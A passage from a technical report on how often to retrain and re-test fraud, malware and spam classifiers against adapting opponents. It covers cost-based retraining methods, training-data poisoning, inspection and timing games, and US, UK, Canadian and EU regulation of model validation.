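A fixed interval doesn't change with what the team learns between tests. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes a method, CARA, for deciding after each batch of data whether to retrain. It compares the estimated harm from keeping the old model with the cost of training a new one.

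To estimate the harm for an incoming item, CARA adds up the model's mistakes on recent labelled items, giving more weight to items similar to the incoming one. It then subtracts the same sum for the model's training data. Mistakes on a kind of item that no longer arrives therefore count for little. The operator expresses the burden of retraining in the same unit, for instance by deciding that one retraining is worth 150 wrong predictions.

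CARA has three versions. One retrains when the estimated harm passes a threshold, another when the harm accumulated since the last retraining passes a threshold, and the third at a fixed interval. CARA sets the threshold or interval to the value that would have cost least on past data.

On electricity price data, the threshold version cost 8% more than the best schedule in hindsight. Retraining on alarms cost 157% more than that schedule with DDM and 286% more with ADWIN. The fixed interval cost 64% more, which was worse than never retraining. But on flight delay data, the fixed interval did as well as the other versions, costing about 5% more than the best schedule.

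CARA's advantage came mainly from retraining less. On the electricity data, CARA's threshold version retrained 2.4 times on average and ADWIN 20 times, but ADWIN's models were right 72% of the time, compared with 68% for CARA's. The comparison also measured cost by CARA's own estimate of harm, which the alarms could not take into account.

### Forecasting the next loss

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, count actual errors and try to predict them. If retraining costs c, each mistake costs e, and the model makes N predictions per period, they define α = c/(eN) and minimise

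total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods).

If a classifier makes 300,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs $2 and retraining costs $20,000, then α is 0.033. Retraining pays for itself if the monthly reductions in error rate add up to more than 3.3 percentage points, for example 1.2 points a month for three months.

They also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let H be the number of periods ahead, and G the most that one extra period of newer training data can change the error rate. After r retrainings, one more can bring in at most H − r periods of newer data and help for at most H − r periods, so it saves at most G(H − r)². Comparing this with α leads to

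number of retrainings ≤ H − √(α/G).

Over 12 months, with G at 0.01 and α at 0.25, the limit is 7. A result below 1 means the team shouldn't retrain at all.

The limit is loose. On one simulated data set, the best schedule had no retraining once α reached about 0.5, but the formula ruled out retraining only above 0.96. The limit is also too low when retraining is very cheap. If every retraining saves more in its first month than it costs, the best plan is to retrain in all 12 months, but the formula always gives a limit below 12.

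Regol and colleagues decide when to retrain by forecasting the error rate of each possible model in each future period. They fit a linear regression to past models' results, using when each model was trained, when it was tested, the time between the two, and how much the average inputs have recently shifted. The program then estimates a range of possible total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower for retraining, so it compares the two options by a bad outcome instead of a typical one.

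The test covered eight future periods on seven data sets. The table gives total cost over a range of values of α. For each data set, it shows the best of the three CARA versions and the best of six alarm settings.

| Data | Forecasts | CARA | Drift alarms | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.578 | 2.715 | 2.810 | 2.422 |
| Flight delays | 2.287 | 2.275 | 2.635 | 2.230 |
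| Wildlife photos | 3.050 | 3.753 | 3.737 | 2.497 |
| Game reviews | 0.3189 | 0.3202 | 0.3217 | 0.3170 |
| Yelp review spam | 0.1293 | 0.1294 | 0.1298 | 0.1275 |
| Simulated change in inputs | 0.383 | 0.384 | 0.389 | 0.372 |
| Simulated change in correct labels | 0.067 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

Forecasting was best on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was best on flight delays. The gain was large only for wildlife photos, at 18%, and was less than 0.1% on review spam. Forecasting also retrained too rarely when the cost of retraining was low. On the electricity data with α at 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule in hindsight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

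A rough guess at α seems to be good enough, since on the game reviews the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far off. However, on the same data, when retraining costs were low, the method retrained about as often as it should but at the wrong times.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) also provides evidence that good timing beats a fixed schedule. It reports that a cautious rule learned from past results did better than a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, even with delayed labels. Dasari's fixed schedules usually beat alarms, but those alarms followed simple rules and didn't weigh the cost of acting.

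### Forecasts when an opponent chooses the next change

Forecasting works only if past errors help to predict future ones. That is plausible for electricity prices and flight delays, which don't change in response to the model. But opponents adapt to the model, which biases the forecast in favour of retraining.

To predict how well a replacement would perform, the team has to test undeployed models on attacks that opponents designed to beat the deployed one. If the forecast error rate is 2% and opponents raise it to 4% by adapting to the replacement, a retraining that looked worthwhile may not pay for itself.

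The results on Yelp spam don't settle the matter, even though fake reviewers are real opponents. In these data, a review counts as spam if Yelp filtered it out and as legitimate if Yelp recommended it. A fake review that got past Yelp's filter is labeled legitimate, so the data contain no labeled examples of successful evasion to predict.

A malware detector's performance can be hard to forecast even when no opponent is targeting that model. In the yearly scores that Haque and colleagues measured, performance later recovered and then fell, and a line through the first few scores would have missed both changes.

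Averages such as r and L are safer than a forecast of the next failure, because they don't depend on guessing its date. They can still go out of date if opponents get faster, so recent evasions should count for more than old ones. A forecast can bring a revalidation forward when ordinary drift looks bad, but shouldn't push it later than the interval based on evasions. Munford describes a schedule for an operator who trusts no estimate of when failure will come. Derman worked it out in 1961 to minimise the worst possible expected cost, and it still needs a date by which the system is certain to have failed.

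### The risks of frequent retraining

Teams that revalidate often are tempted to retrain each time, and each retraining gives opponents a chance to influence the next model. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, a volume that leads security companies to collect files and retrain automatically. It simulates an opponent who makes small changes to a program, such as adding to the list of outside functions it uses, to get it past early checks and into a detector's training data. As a defence, it proposes screening files with a group of models before training, which slows the process somewhat.

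*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker submits altered files to an antivirus labelling service and looks for ones that get the wrong label. Other companies may later collect those files and train on them. The attacker wants those companies' detectors to misjudge the original files but perform normally on everything else, so a damaged model could easily pass a routine re-test. Yang and colleagues also designed their poisoned files to leave a retrained model's performance on ordinary files largely intact. Waiting longer before training on new files gives wrong labels more time to be corrected, and frequent retraining shortens that wait.

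Updating can also make a detector forget. *MADAR* (2025) found that a Windows malware detector updated monthly on only the newest files lost the ability to recognise older malware families and some harmless programs. An opponent can exploit this by reusing old malware with few or no changes. Earlier work cited in *MADAR* found that detectors forget less if some old files stay in the training data. The risk of forgetting is another reason to keep old attacks in every re-test.

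A new model can make new mistakes even when it is better overall. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) measures this with the negative flip rate, the share of items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model catches 900 of 1,000 malicious apps and the new one catches 920. The new model may catch 50 apps that the old one missed but miss 30 that the old one caught, a negative flip rate of 3%. Those 30 could include a malware family that customers believed they were safe from. A team can find these new misses before release by running both models on the same files.

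Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to trial a retrained model before keeping it. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a system that puts each retrained model through a two-stage trial on live data and restores the old model if the new one does badly. When retraining once cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. At higher retraining costs, the full system beat alarm-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no retraining on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs.

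Their experiments weighted every wrong prediction equally. In malware or fraud detection, one faulty release could let through a whole campaign, so a trial is easier to justify there, except when a fast-growing attack needs an urgent fix.

These risks belong in K if the team retrains at every revalidation. Suppose each retraining adds $4,000, and one release in 20 has a fault that costs $30,000, which averages $1,500 per release. K then rises from $5,000 to $10,500, and the best interval rises from 10 days to 14.5. Repairs after a real evasion don't belong in K, because their number depends on the opponents and not on the revalidation schedule. A team that retrains only when a test shows a need can keep testing every 10 days without risking a new model each time.

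## When the opponent knows the schedule

The square-root formulas assume that evasions start at random times. An opponent who knows the test dates can instead start just after a test. If tests run every 30 days, this doubles the average exposure from 15 days to 30, assuming for now that every test finds the evasion and the team fixes it at once. The usual advice is to randomise the dates. Whether that helps depends on what the opponent can see and how long they want to stay.

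### Fixed and random dates compared

Randomising the test dates doesn't help against opponents who can see each test as it happens and start right after it. The exposure then lasts the whole gap until the next test, so if the gaps average 30 days, the exposure does too, however much the gaps vary.

Against an opponent who can't see the tests and starts at a random time, randomising does harm, because a random start is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ,

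average exposure = (μ/2) × (1 + σ²/μ²),

which is lowest when all gaps are equal. If half the gaps last 10 days and half last 50, the mean is still 30, but five starts in six fall in a long gap and the average exposure rises from 15 days to 21.7.

Randomising test times helps against hit-and-run campaigns. An opponent who knows that tests are 30 days apart can run a 10-day campaign between two of them, so no test catches it in progress. If a test is instead equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one ran, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. With a mean gap of 30 days, the chance of a test during the campaign is then 1 − e^(−10/30), or 28%.

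All the schedules in this table average one test every 30 days.

| Schedule | Average exposure, random start | Average exposure, start right after a test | Chance of catching a 10-day campaign begun right after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0% |
| One random day in each 30-day period | 17.5 days | 30 days | 6% |
| A fixed 10-day wait, then an exponential wait averaging 20 days | 21.7 days | 30 days | 0% |
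| Exponential gaps | 30 days | 30 days | 28% |

If a test runs on one random day each month, an opponent who sees it on day 5 knows there won't be another for the next 25 days. Exponentially distributed gaps between tests have no such safe period, but they double the exposure to attacks that start at random times, and about one gap in 20 lasts more than 90 days.

Catching a campaign in progress also matters less for a classifier than for many other things people inspect, because the operator keeps records. A random sample of the whole month's payments can reveal a 10-day campaign after it ends. The money is gone by then, but the team can fix the weakness before someone exploits it again.

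### Inspection games

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether another party is keeping to the rules. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental monitoring.

The inspection game closest to revalidation has a final inspection on a known date and one earlier inspection whose date the inspector chooses. The violator wants the violation to go undiscovered for as long as possible. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) shows that if the violator knows the earlier date, the violation can last at least half the period. If the inspector hides the date and randomises it well, the expected time to discovery falls towards 1/e of the period, or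 about 37%, as the number of possible dates grows. It is 46% with 3 possible dates, 39% with 12 and 37% with 100.

If a team runs a known test every 90 days and one extra test in between, hiding the extra date would cut the worst expected exposure from 45 days to about 33. The team does best by picking the hidden date at random from the first 57 days, with each day somewhat more likely than the one before. An opponent who waits longer is more likely to start after the hidden test has passed, but has less time left before the next known test. With these odds, the two effects cancel, so no starting day in that window is better than another.

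This gain disappears if the opponent can see the hidden test happen. It can either attack from the start until the hidden test, or wait for that test and then attack until the final one. Together the two options cover all 90 days, so the better one lasts at least 45 days on average, as if the date had been public.

Tests also make mistakes. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, solved the game for an inspection that misses a violation with probability β and raises a false alarm with probability α. The violator learns of the inspection only if it raises an alarm, and starts immediately after a false one. Their formula gives these values for a 90-day period:

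| Missed violations (β) | False alarms (α) | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33 days |
| 0% | 10% | 34 days |
| 20% | 0% | 40 days |
| 20% | 10% | 41 days |

Missing one evasion in five therefore cancels more than half of the benefit of keeping the test schedule secret, while false alarms have little effect. A team with limited money would probably gain more from improving its test sample than from hiding its schedule.

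### FlipIt

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied a longer contest, in which an attacker and a defender fight over one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time. A move costs something and gives that player control, but neither player can see who is in control without moving. Over a long game, each player's payoff is

benefit = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per day),

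with the cost measured in days of control. One of their examples resembles revalidation closely: a customer audits a cloud storage company, and each audit forces the company back to the level of service it promised.

For a classifier, the defender's move is a test and any repair that follows, and the attacker's move is a new evasion. If the defender moves every 30 days and the attacker every 60, each on a regular cycle the other can't observe, the attacker is in control 25% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that when neither player gets any feedback, moving at regular intervals from a random starting date beats every other schedule that has the same average rate and draws the gaps between moves independently.

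The result changes if the attacker learns, on each move, when the defender last moved. If the defender moves at regular intervals, the attacker can work out every future date from one such observation. The attacker then moves right after each defence and keeps control almost all the time.

If the gaps between tests follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last test ran doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is to introduce new tricks at regular intervals or to give up. Suppose a new trick costs $5,000 and earns $500 a day while the attacker has control, so it takes 10 days of control to recover the cost. If the defender's tests are 30 days apart on average, the attacker does best to introduce a new trick about every 36 days and has control 58% of the time, compared with nearly 100% under a fixed 30-day schedule.

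In simulations, adding a fixed wait before each exponential wait raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140% over exponential waits alone. When the attacker's moves cost 1.5 times as much as the defender's, the benefit rose from 0.33 to 0.63. But the fixed wait would also give attackers a safe period for a hit-and-run campaign, which FlipIt's attacker has no reason to run.

Testing often enough can make evasion unprofitable. In the $5,000 example, an attacker without feedback gives up if regular tests are less than 20 days apart, because the average evasion then lasts under 10 days. An attacker who knows the date of the last test can start right after it and evade until the next one, so the tests have to be less than 10 days apart.

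### A case for publishing the schedule

In *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) model an attacker who sees every defensive move immediately but needs some time for each attack to succeed. In this model, the defender does best by moving on a regular schedule, and the attacker does best by attacking immediately after each defensive move or not at all. The paper notes that this contradicts FlipIt's advice to randomise.

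The disagreement comes mainly from when the attacker learns of a defence. In FlipIt, the attacker discovers the loss of control only on their next move, so defending at random dates leaves them locked out without knowing it. An attacker who notices immediately can start preparing the next attack at once, and uneven gaps between defences can then increase exposure. If an attack takes 10 days to prepare, gaps of 30 days leave 20 days of exposure each. Alternating gaps of 5 and 55 days leave 0 and 45 days, an average of 22.5 per gap.

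Most opponents of a classifier are closer to the second kind. They can't see a revalidation that finds nothing, but they notice a fix when their payments start to fail. FlipIt's assumption fits better where the operator hides the result, as Facebook did by showing phishers messages that were hidden from everyone else.

Laszka and colleagues also recommend announcing the schedule, because a credible promise to test often can deter an attack. In their standard example, if one unit of time is 10 days, the average attack lasts 10 days. Without an announcement, the defender in their model acts every 40 days and the attacker strikes each time. If the defender commits to acting every 18 days, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and the defender's total cost falls by about 45% even though it acts more often.

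Opponents are harder to deter when they share tricks. A trick that costs $10,000 and earns one group $500 a day loses money if tests come every 18 days. If ten groups split the cost, each recovers its $1,000 share in two days.

Many opponents ignore any single operator's schedule. In a companion paper, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) give spam and phishing as typical untargeted attacks. Senders who attack thousands of companies won't time a campaign around one company's tests, so their evasions start at effectively random times, and evenly spaced tests are best.

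### Choosing a classifier for its later performance

An operator can also choose a classifier that loses less when opponents adapt. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2011), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, model this as a game in which the opponent moves first:

1. The opponent chooses a way T of disguising bad items.
2. The defender sees the disguised items and refits the classifier, giving the best rule h_T against that disguise.
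3. The opponent earns W(T), the average profit from disguised items, counting zero for those that h_T blocks.

The opponent expects the classifier to be refitted, so it picks the T that gives it the largest gain, W(T), after the refit. Neither side then gains by changing, and the remaining error rate shows how well the classifier will do in the long run. Dalvi's spammer planned against the original filter and didn't expect it to change.

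Features that work best at first can do badly once opponents adapt. In one simulation, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared 2,300 sets of three features. The feature that best separated the classes was present in 99% of bad items and 1% of good ones, but it was easy to disguise and appeared in six of the ten worst sets. After adaptation, the worst set misclassified 51% of items and the best set 5%.

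The researchers also ran tests on 5,850 loan applications from the online lender Lending Club, where applicants can lie about themselves. A simple classifier was 90% accurate before any lying. Its accuracy fell to about 61% if lies were free, and to 72% if there was a $500 penalty for each step of improvement in certain details, such as the credit score. Penalties of $300 to $600 gave similar results. The fall may be exaggerated, because the researchers created some of the "bad" applications by worsening the incomes and credit scores on withdrawn ones, which made them easy to recognise at first.

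Even a small loss of value can discourage opponents from disguising an item. In simulations from *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, disguises that didn't reduce an item's value raised the opponent's gain from 0.19 to 0.50. When each unit of change removed a fifth of the item's value, the best disguise they found raised the gain only to 0.20.

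The model doesn't include time, so a team can't use it to set a re-testing interval, but it does help the team interpret a test. If the model predicts 72% accuracy after opponents adapt and a re-test measures 72%, refitting on the same features will probably achieve little. The team needs features that are harder to fake, such as verified income.

### Where the games fit badly

FlipIt has one attacker, who has either full control or none. A fraud team faces many groups, and a new trick may halve recall for one kind of payment without affecting the rest. A test that ends one group's evasion doesn't affect another's. Days of exposure therefore need weighting by the harm done each day, and the 58% in the FlipIt example does not predict how much fraud will be missed.

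A move in FlipIt also restores control at once, whereas a revalidation may miss the evasion or lead to a repair that takes weeks. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions a variant by Pham and Cid that is closer to revalidation. Its players can check who has control before deciding whether to move, much as a team tests a classifier before retraining it.

When labels arrive late, an opponent gets the longest run by starting just after the test's sample closes, rather than just after the test itself. If labels take 30 days, a test on 1 July can judge only payments made by about 1 June. It misses an evasion that began on 2 June, even though the evasion has been running for four weeks. With monthly tests, an evasion can therefore run for 30 to 60 days before a test can detect it.

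Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015) point out in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments* that these games are also commonly limited by the assumption that the cost and effectiveness of each action stay the same over time. That assumption fails when an opponent gets better tools or a defender releases a new model.

### What to keep secret

For most operators, regular test dates are a reasonable default, and hiding them adds little. Hidden extra tests are worth having where a short campaign pays well, as in payment fraud. They work best if the team delays or disguises its visible response to what they find, though this is better suited to small evasions than to fast-growing ones.

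Protecting the test sample matters more than protecting the test dates. An opponent who knows that reviewers check only payments above $100 can stay below $100 indefinitely, whatever the schedule. If testers draw the sample at random when the test begins, nobody, including the developers, can know its contents in advance.

A threshold is harder to hide from opponents who keep sending variants, so a team should test as if those opponents will eventually find it.

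Auditors need much of the information that should be kept from opponents. To judge whether a schedule worked, they need the date and result of every test, including those that found nothing, along with the samples, labels and thresholds in use at the time. Auditors can receive most of this after the test, when it is less useful to an opponent.

Random test dates make auditing harder, because a team could skip an inconvenient test and blame chance. If the gaps between tests are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, about one in seven lasts more than 60 days, so a long gap doesn't prove that the team skipped a test. The team can solve this by drawing the next quarter's dates in advance and giving the auditor a sealed copy to compare with the test records afterwards. A maximum gap would also prevent chance delays from leaving the classifier untested for months.

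## What regulators and test bodies require

An auditor can enforce a maximum time between tests only if someone has set one, and regulators rarely do. Most let the operator choose the interval and list events that should prompt an earlier review, usually a change to the model or a fall in its performance. When the rules set a yearly deadline, it tends to apply to a risk assessment or a signed certificate, which a company can often complete without measuring recall on a fresh sample.

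### The yearly review for US banks

From 2011 to 2026, US bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), asked banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted".

Under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the yearly review had to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough, but it could end by simply affirming earlier work. A bank could arguably meet the yearly requirement for a fraud model by checking that last year's report still seemed right, without testing the model on newly labelled payments. The agencies also called it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some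 fixed interval", but didn't specify how long that should be.

Other parts of the 2011 text are better suited to classifiers whose opponents adapt. The agencies expected banks to validate material changes to a model, and to redevelop a model if its results kept falling outside an acceptable range. When a model's outcomes take a long time to arrive, they recommended using early-warning measures very shortly after release, then analyzing the trend. In a fraud model, that trend would show performance changing as opponents adapt.

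The agencies also wanted banks to analyse how often staff overruled a model, because frequent overruling suggests that the model needs revision. In fraud work, this analysis mostly reveals false alarms, because investigators rarely see the payments that the model let through.

### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their model risk management guidance, SR 11-7, with the shorter SR 26-2. Patomak's consultancy note *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the yearly review is gone. According to the Federal Reserve, the timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, the limits of the data, and other practical constraints.

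Some of these factors support testing fraud models often, because banks may refit them every month. Data limitations could support either more or less frequent tests. A bank whose fraud labels arrive months late might test less often because each test is hard to build, or more often because problems stay hidden for longer. The list does not include how quickly opponents respond.

When a model's performance deviates meaningfully from expectations, banks generally consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The agencies accept that an urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. That would cover an emergency fix for a fast-growing attack.

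SR 26-2 omits much of the older guidance's detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists early-warning measures, analysis of overruled decisions and side-by-side testing of old and adjusted models among the topics that SR 26-2 no longer covers at length. A fraud team still has good reason to keep all three practices.

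The new text also has little force. The agencies will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although a footnote says they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models. They have since narrowed the scope for such action too. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule with the FDIC on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that examiners issue. In a related bulletin, the OCC (2026) told examiners to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. An overdue test alone is therefore unlikely to get a bank into trouble, but a large fraud loss that the test would have prevented might.

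SR 26-2 covers only part of a typical fraud defence. A bank might use a fixed rule that blocks a card after five declined payments, a statistical model that scores every payment, and a language model that reads customers' messages for signs of a scam. Only the statistical model is in scope. The agencies exclude deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as the card block, and generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. But a fraudster who discovers the five-decline rule will stop at four, so the rule needs re-testing as much as the model does.

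American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the guidance's gap on AI, objecting that bankers would have to sort out many of the problems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared on 9 July.

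The OCC then acted alone, issuing a framework for its examiners in a notice of 4 November 2026, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists fraud detection among the uses that examiners may look at. It sets no requirements and no re-testing interval. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may also set its monitoring thresholds partly by how fast the system changes, and track rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. Tracking rare events would help catch short failures that a monthly average hides.

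### The lost statement on money laundering

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) dealt more directly with opponents who adapt than other model-risk texts for US banks. It covered the automated monitoring that many banks use to meet their legal duty to look for money laundering and report suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these models may need quick adjustments as criminal behaviour changes. A bank could set a policy for making less important changes without revalidation, or could revalidate only the part of the model it had changed.

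Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert for transfers of $3,000 or more, and launderers start sending $2,900. A bank whose policy treats lowering the threshold as a minor change could lower it to $2,000 the same day and run the full test later. If the policy required a full test before every change, the launderers might be able to keep sending $2,900 transfers undetected for weeks.

The statement also described periodic tests of thresholds and filtering criteria, and independent validation of the whole system, as part of prudent management. It acknowledged that banks often don't learn the true outcome of the activity they report, which rules out some of the usual tests.

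When the agencies withdrew SR 11-7, they also withdrew the statement and, as Orrick points out, did not replace it. Banks can probably still make small changes quickly, since SR 26-2 lets validation vary with the scope of a change. But a team that wants to respond the same day can no longer point a cautious compliance department to a sentence from the supervisors that favours speed.

The underlying law hasn't changed. Mondaq's *Agencies review supervisory model risk management guidance and BSA/AML compliance*, a commentary on the 2021 statement, notes that the law requires banks' monitoring systems to be reasonably designed and based on risk. It argues that a regulator could easily decide that a system without proper review and testing falls short. This argument rests on the law itself, so it still applies after the withdrawal.

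### Flexibility or a fixed minimum

The OCC had started to loosen the expectation of yearly validation before SR 26-2. In October 2025, it told community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) in *Model Risk Management* (2025) that they did not have to validate their models every year. It said some banks had read "some fixed interval" as a year, and even small banks with simple models had done full annual validations or set up their own modelling teams. The OCC promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models, as long as the bank had chosen the frequency reasonably.

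Requiring every model to be validated yearly can take effort away from the models that need it most. Suppose a bank has 20 models, one of them for fraud, and can do 24 validations a year. If every model needs one a year, four are left over and the fraud model can have five in total. If 12 of the slower-changing models can be validated every two years instead, that frees an average of six more a year, and the fraud model can have 11, or nearly one a month.

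Yearly testing is also a poor target for a classifier with active opponents. In the earlier example of sudden evasions, testing once a year would cost about 18 times as much as testing every 10 days, the best interval. A team that tests only as often as the law requires could comply fully and still allow a great deal of damage.

One reason to set a minimum testing frequency is that a team that rarely tests finds few evasions, and so calculates that it can wait a long time between tests. Some detectors lose much of their performance within a year, and a fixed test date at least limits how long that can go unnoticed. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave a related reason in 2011, warning that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times.

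Customers and shops also sometimes bear part of the cost of a missed fraud, so the testing interval that is cheapest for the bank can be too long for everyone else. A bank under pressure to cut spending may test even less often, and an examiner who can't point to a minimum testing frequency will find it harder to object.

Politicians disagree about how much discretion examiners should have. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap their new limits on supervisory criticism, concerned that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI risks.

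A maximum gap between tests seems worth having if it varies by model. A bank could set the gap for each model, write down its reasons before the period starts and let an examiner challenge them. For a fraud model, almost any honest calculation will give a gap much shorter than a year.

### Britain, Canada and New York

British and Canadian supervisors both base the frequency of review on a model's risk and set no single minimum for all models. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024, applies to British banks and similar firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It covers every model that informs business decisions at those firms, including models bought from vendors. A fraud model at a large bank is therefore usually in scope, but the same product at a small bank without that permission is not.

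Firms sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and carry out the periodic revalidation that the PRA expects at a frequency consistent with each model's tier. The National Law Review notes that the tiering itself is also subject to periodic validation.

Unlike the US agencies, the PRA addresses models that keep adjusting themselves. Its final policy, *PS6/23*, combined its expectations for these models with those for model changes in general. KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) explains that firms must assess the sum of these small changes over a sufficiently long period and decide whether the model needs intervention. If a fraud model raises its threshold by 1% every week, the threshold will be 68% higher after a year, but a rule that requires a review only after a large single change would never apply.

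*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. The guideline will replace a 2017 version for deposit-taking institutions, according to Austin and Ariganello (2026) in *Client Advisory*. Under the guideline, each institution gives every model a risk rating, which determines how often and how thoroughly it reviews and monitors the model.

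Institutions also have to update the rating regularly and after trigger events. OSFI's examples are a drop in performance and a material change in the model's use, data or infrastructure. In a letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI leaves it to each institution to set the criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed.

These ratings may work poorly for fraud classifiers. Materiality and complexity reflect how much harm a failure could do and how hard it would be to understand, but they are weak guides to how soon a failure is likely. A simple fraud model that protects a modest portfolio could get a low rating and a long interval, even though opponents attack it every day. A bank can correct for this by adding the speed of past evasions to its rating criteria, which OSFI's list of factors doesn't rule out.

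Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's regulations has been in force since January 2017 and binds state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, money transmitters and cheque cashers. These institutions must test a transaction monitoring system end to end before and after introducing it, including its detection logic and any relevant model validation. They must also keep analysing whether its scenarios, thresholds and assumptions are still relevant.

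Institutions update the system at intervals based on risk, since the state sets no fixed interval. They also take account of changes in the law and regulators' warnings, so a warning about a new laundering method can prompt a review before an institution has measured any failure of its own. The only fixed date is 15 April, the annual deadline for the board or a senior officer to certify compliance. Certification doesn't require a test on that date, but it gives whoever signs a strong reason to ask when the last test took place.

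### Online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, at least once a year. They must also do so before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least once a year, they must also have an independent auditor check their compliance with the Act, at their own expense.

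Under the Act, each risk assessment must cover the effects of intentional manipulation, including fake accounts and automated abuse of the service. Platforms may need to respond by testing and adapting their algorithms, among other measures. But the Act sets no minimum recall for a moderation classifier and no deadline for re-testing one, so an auditor can conclude that a company assessed its risks properly even if an individual filter has had no fresh test for months.

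Platforms also have to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest ones do this every six months, broken down by language, so they need some kind of measurement at least that often. However, accuracy is a poor measure when abuse is rare, and an error rate based on successful appeals includes wrongly removed posts but not the abuse the platform missed.

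Britain's Online Safety Act applies to a much wider range of services, including small ones. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, including fraud, and keep the assessment up to date. They must do a further assessment before any significant change to the service's design or operation, and update their existing assessment when Ofcom, the regulator, significantly changes its published account of the risks for that kind of service. Ofcom's guidance recommends a review at least every 12 months.

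Both laws are better suited to changes a platform plans than to changes its opponents make. A company knows when it is about to launch a live-video function, so it can assess the risks first. It gets no notice when opponents start spelling a banned word in a new way. Unless the platform sets up its own alerts, nobody may have to check for such changes until the next scheduled assessment.

### The EU AI Act

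The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and most of the classifiers discussed here are not among them. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud. Spam filters, malware detectors and content moderation are not on the list.

If a bank uses one model both to detect fraud and to decide who gets a loan, the exception does not cover the lending use, which still counts as high-risk. A public authority that uses a fraud score to reduce or withdraw essential benefits may also fall under a separate entry for decisions about eligibility for public assistance. Operators therefore have to classify each use of a model separately.

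Providers of high-risk systems must run "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must write a monitoring plan suited to the technology and its risks. The Act sets no fixed interval. A system needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the Act's requirements, only after a substantial modification. A serious incident or a discovered breach of the requirements leads to reporting or corrective action.

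A system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes the provider planned and documented in the first one. The PRA, by contrast, requires firms to assess the combined effect of many small changes. Post-market monitoring should catch a series of planned updates that goes wrong, but only if the provider measures recall on fresh items instead of relying on the original assessment.

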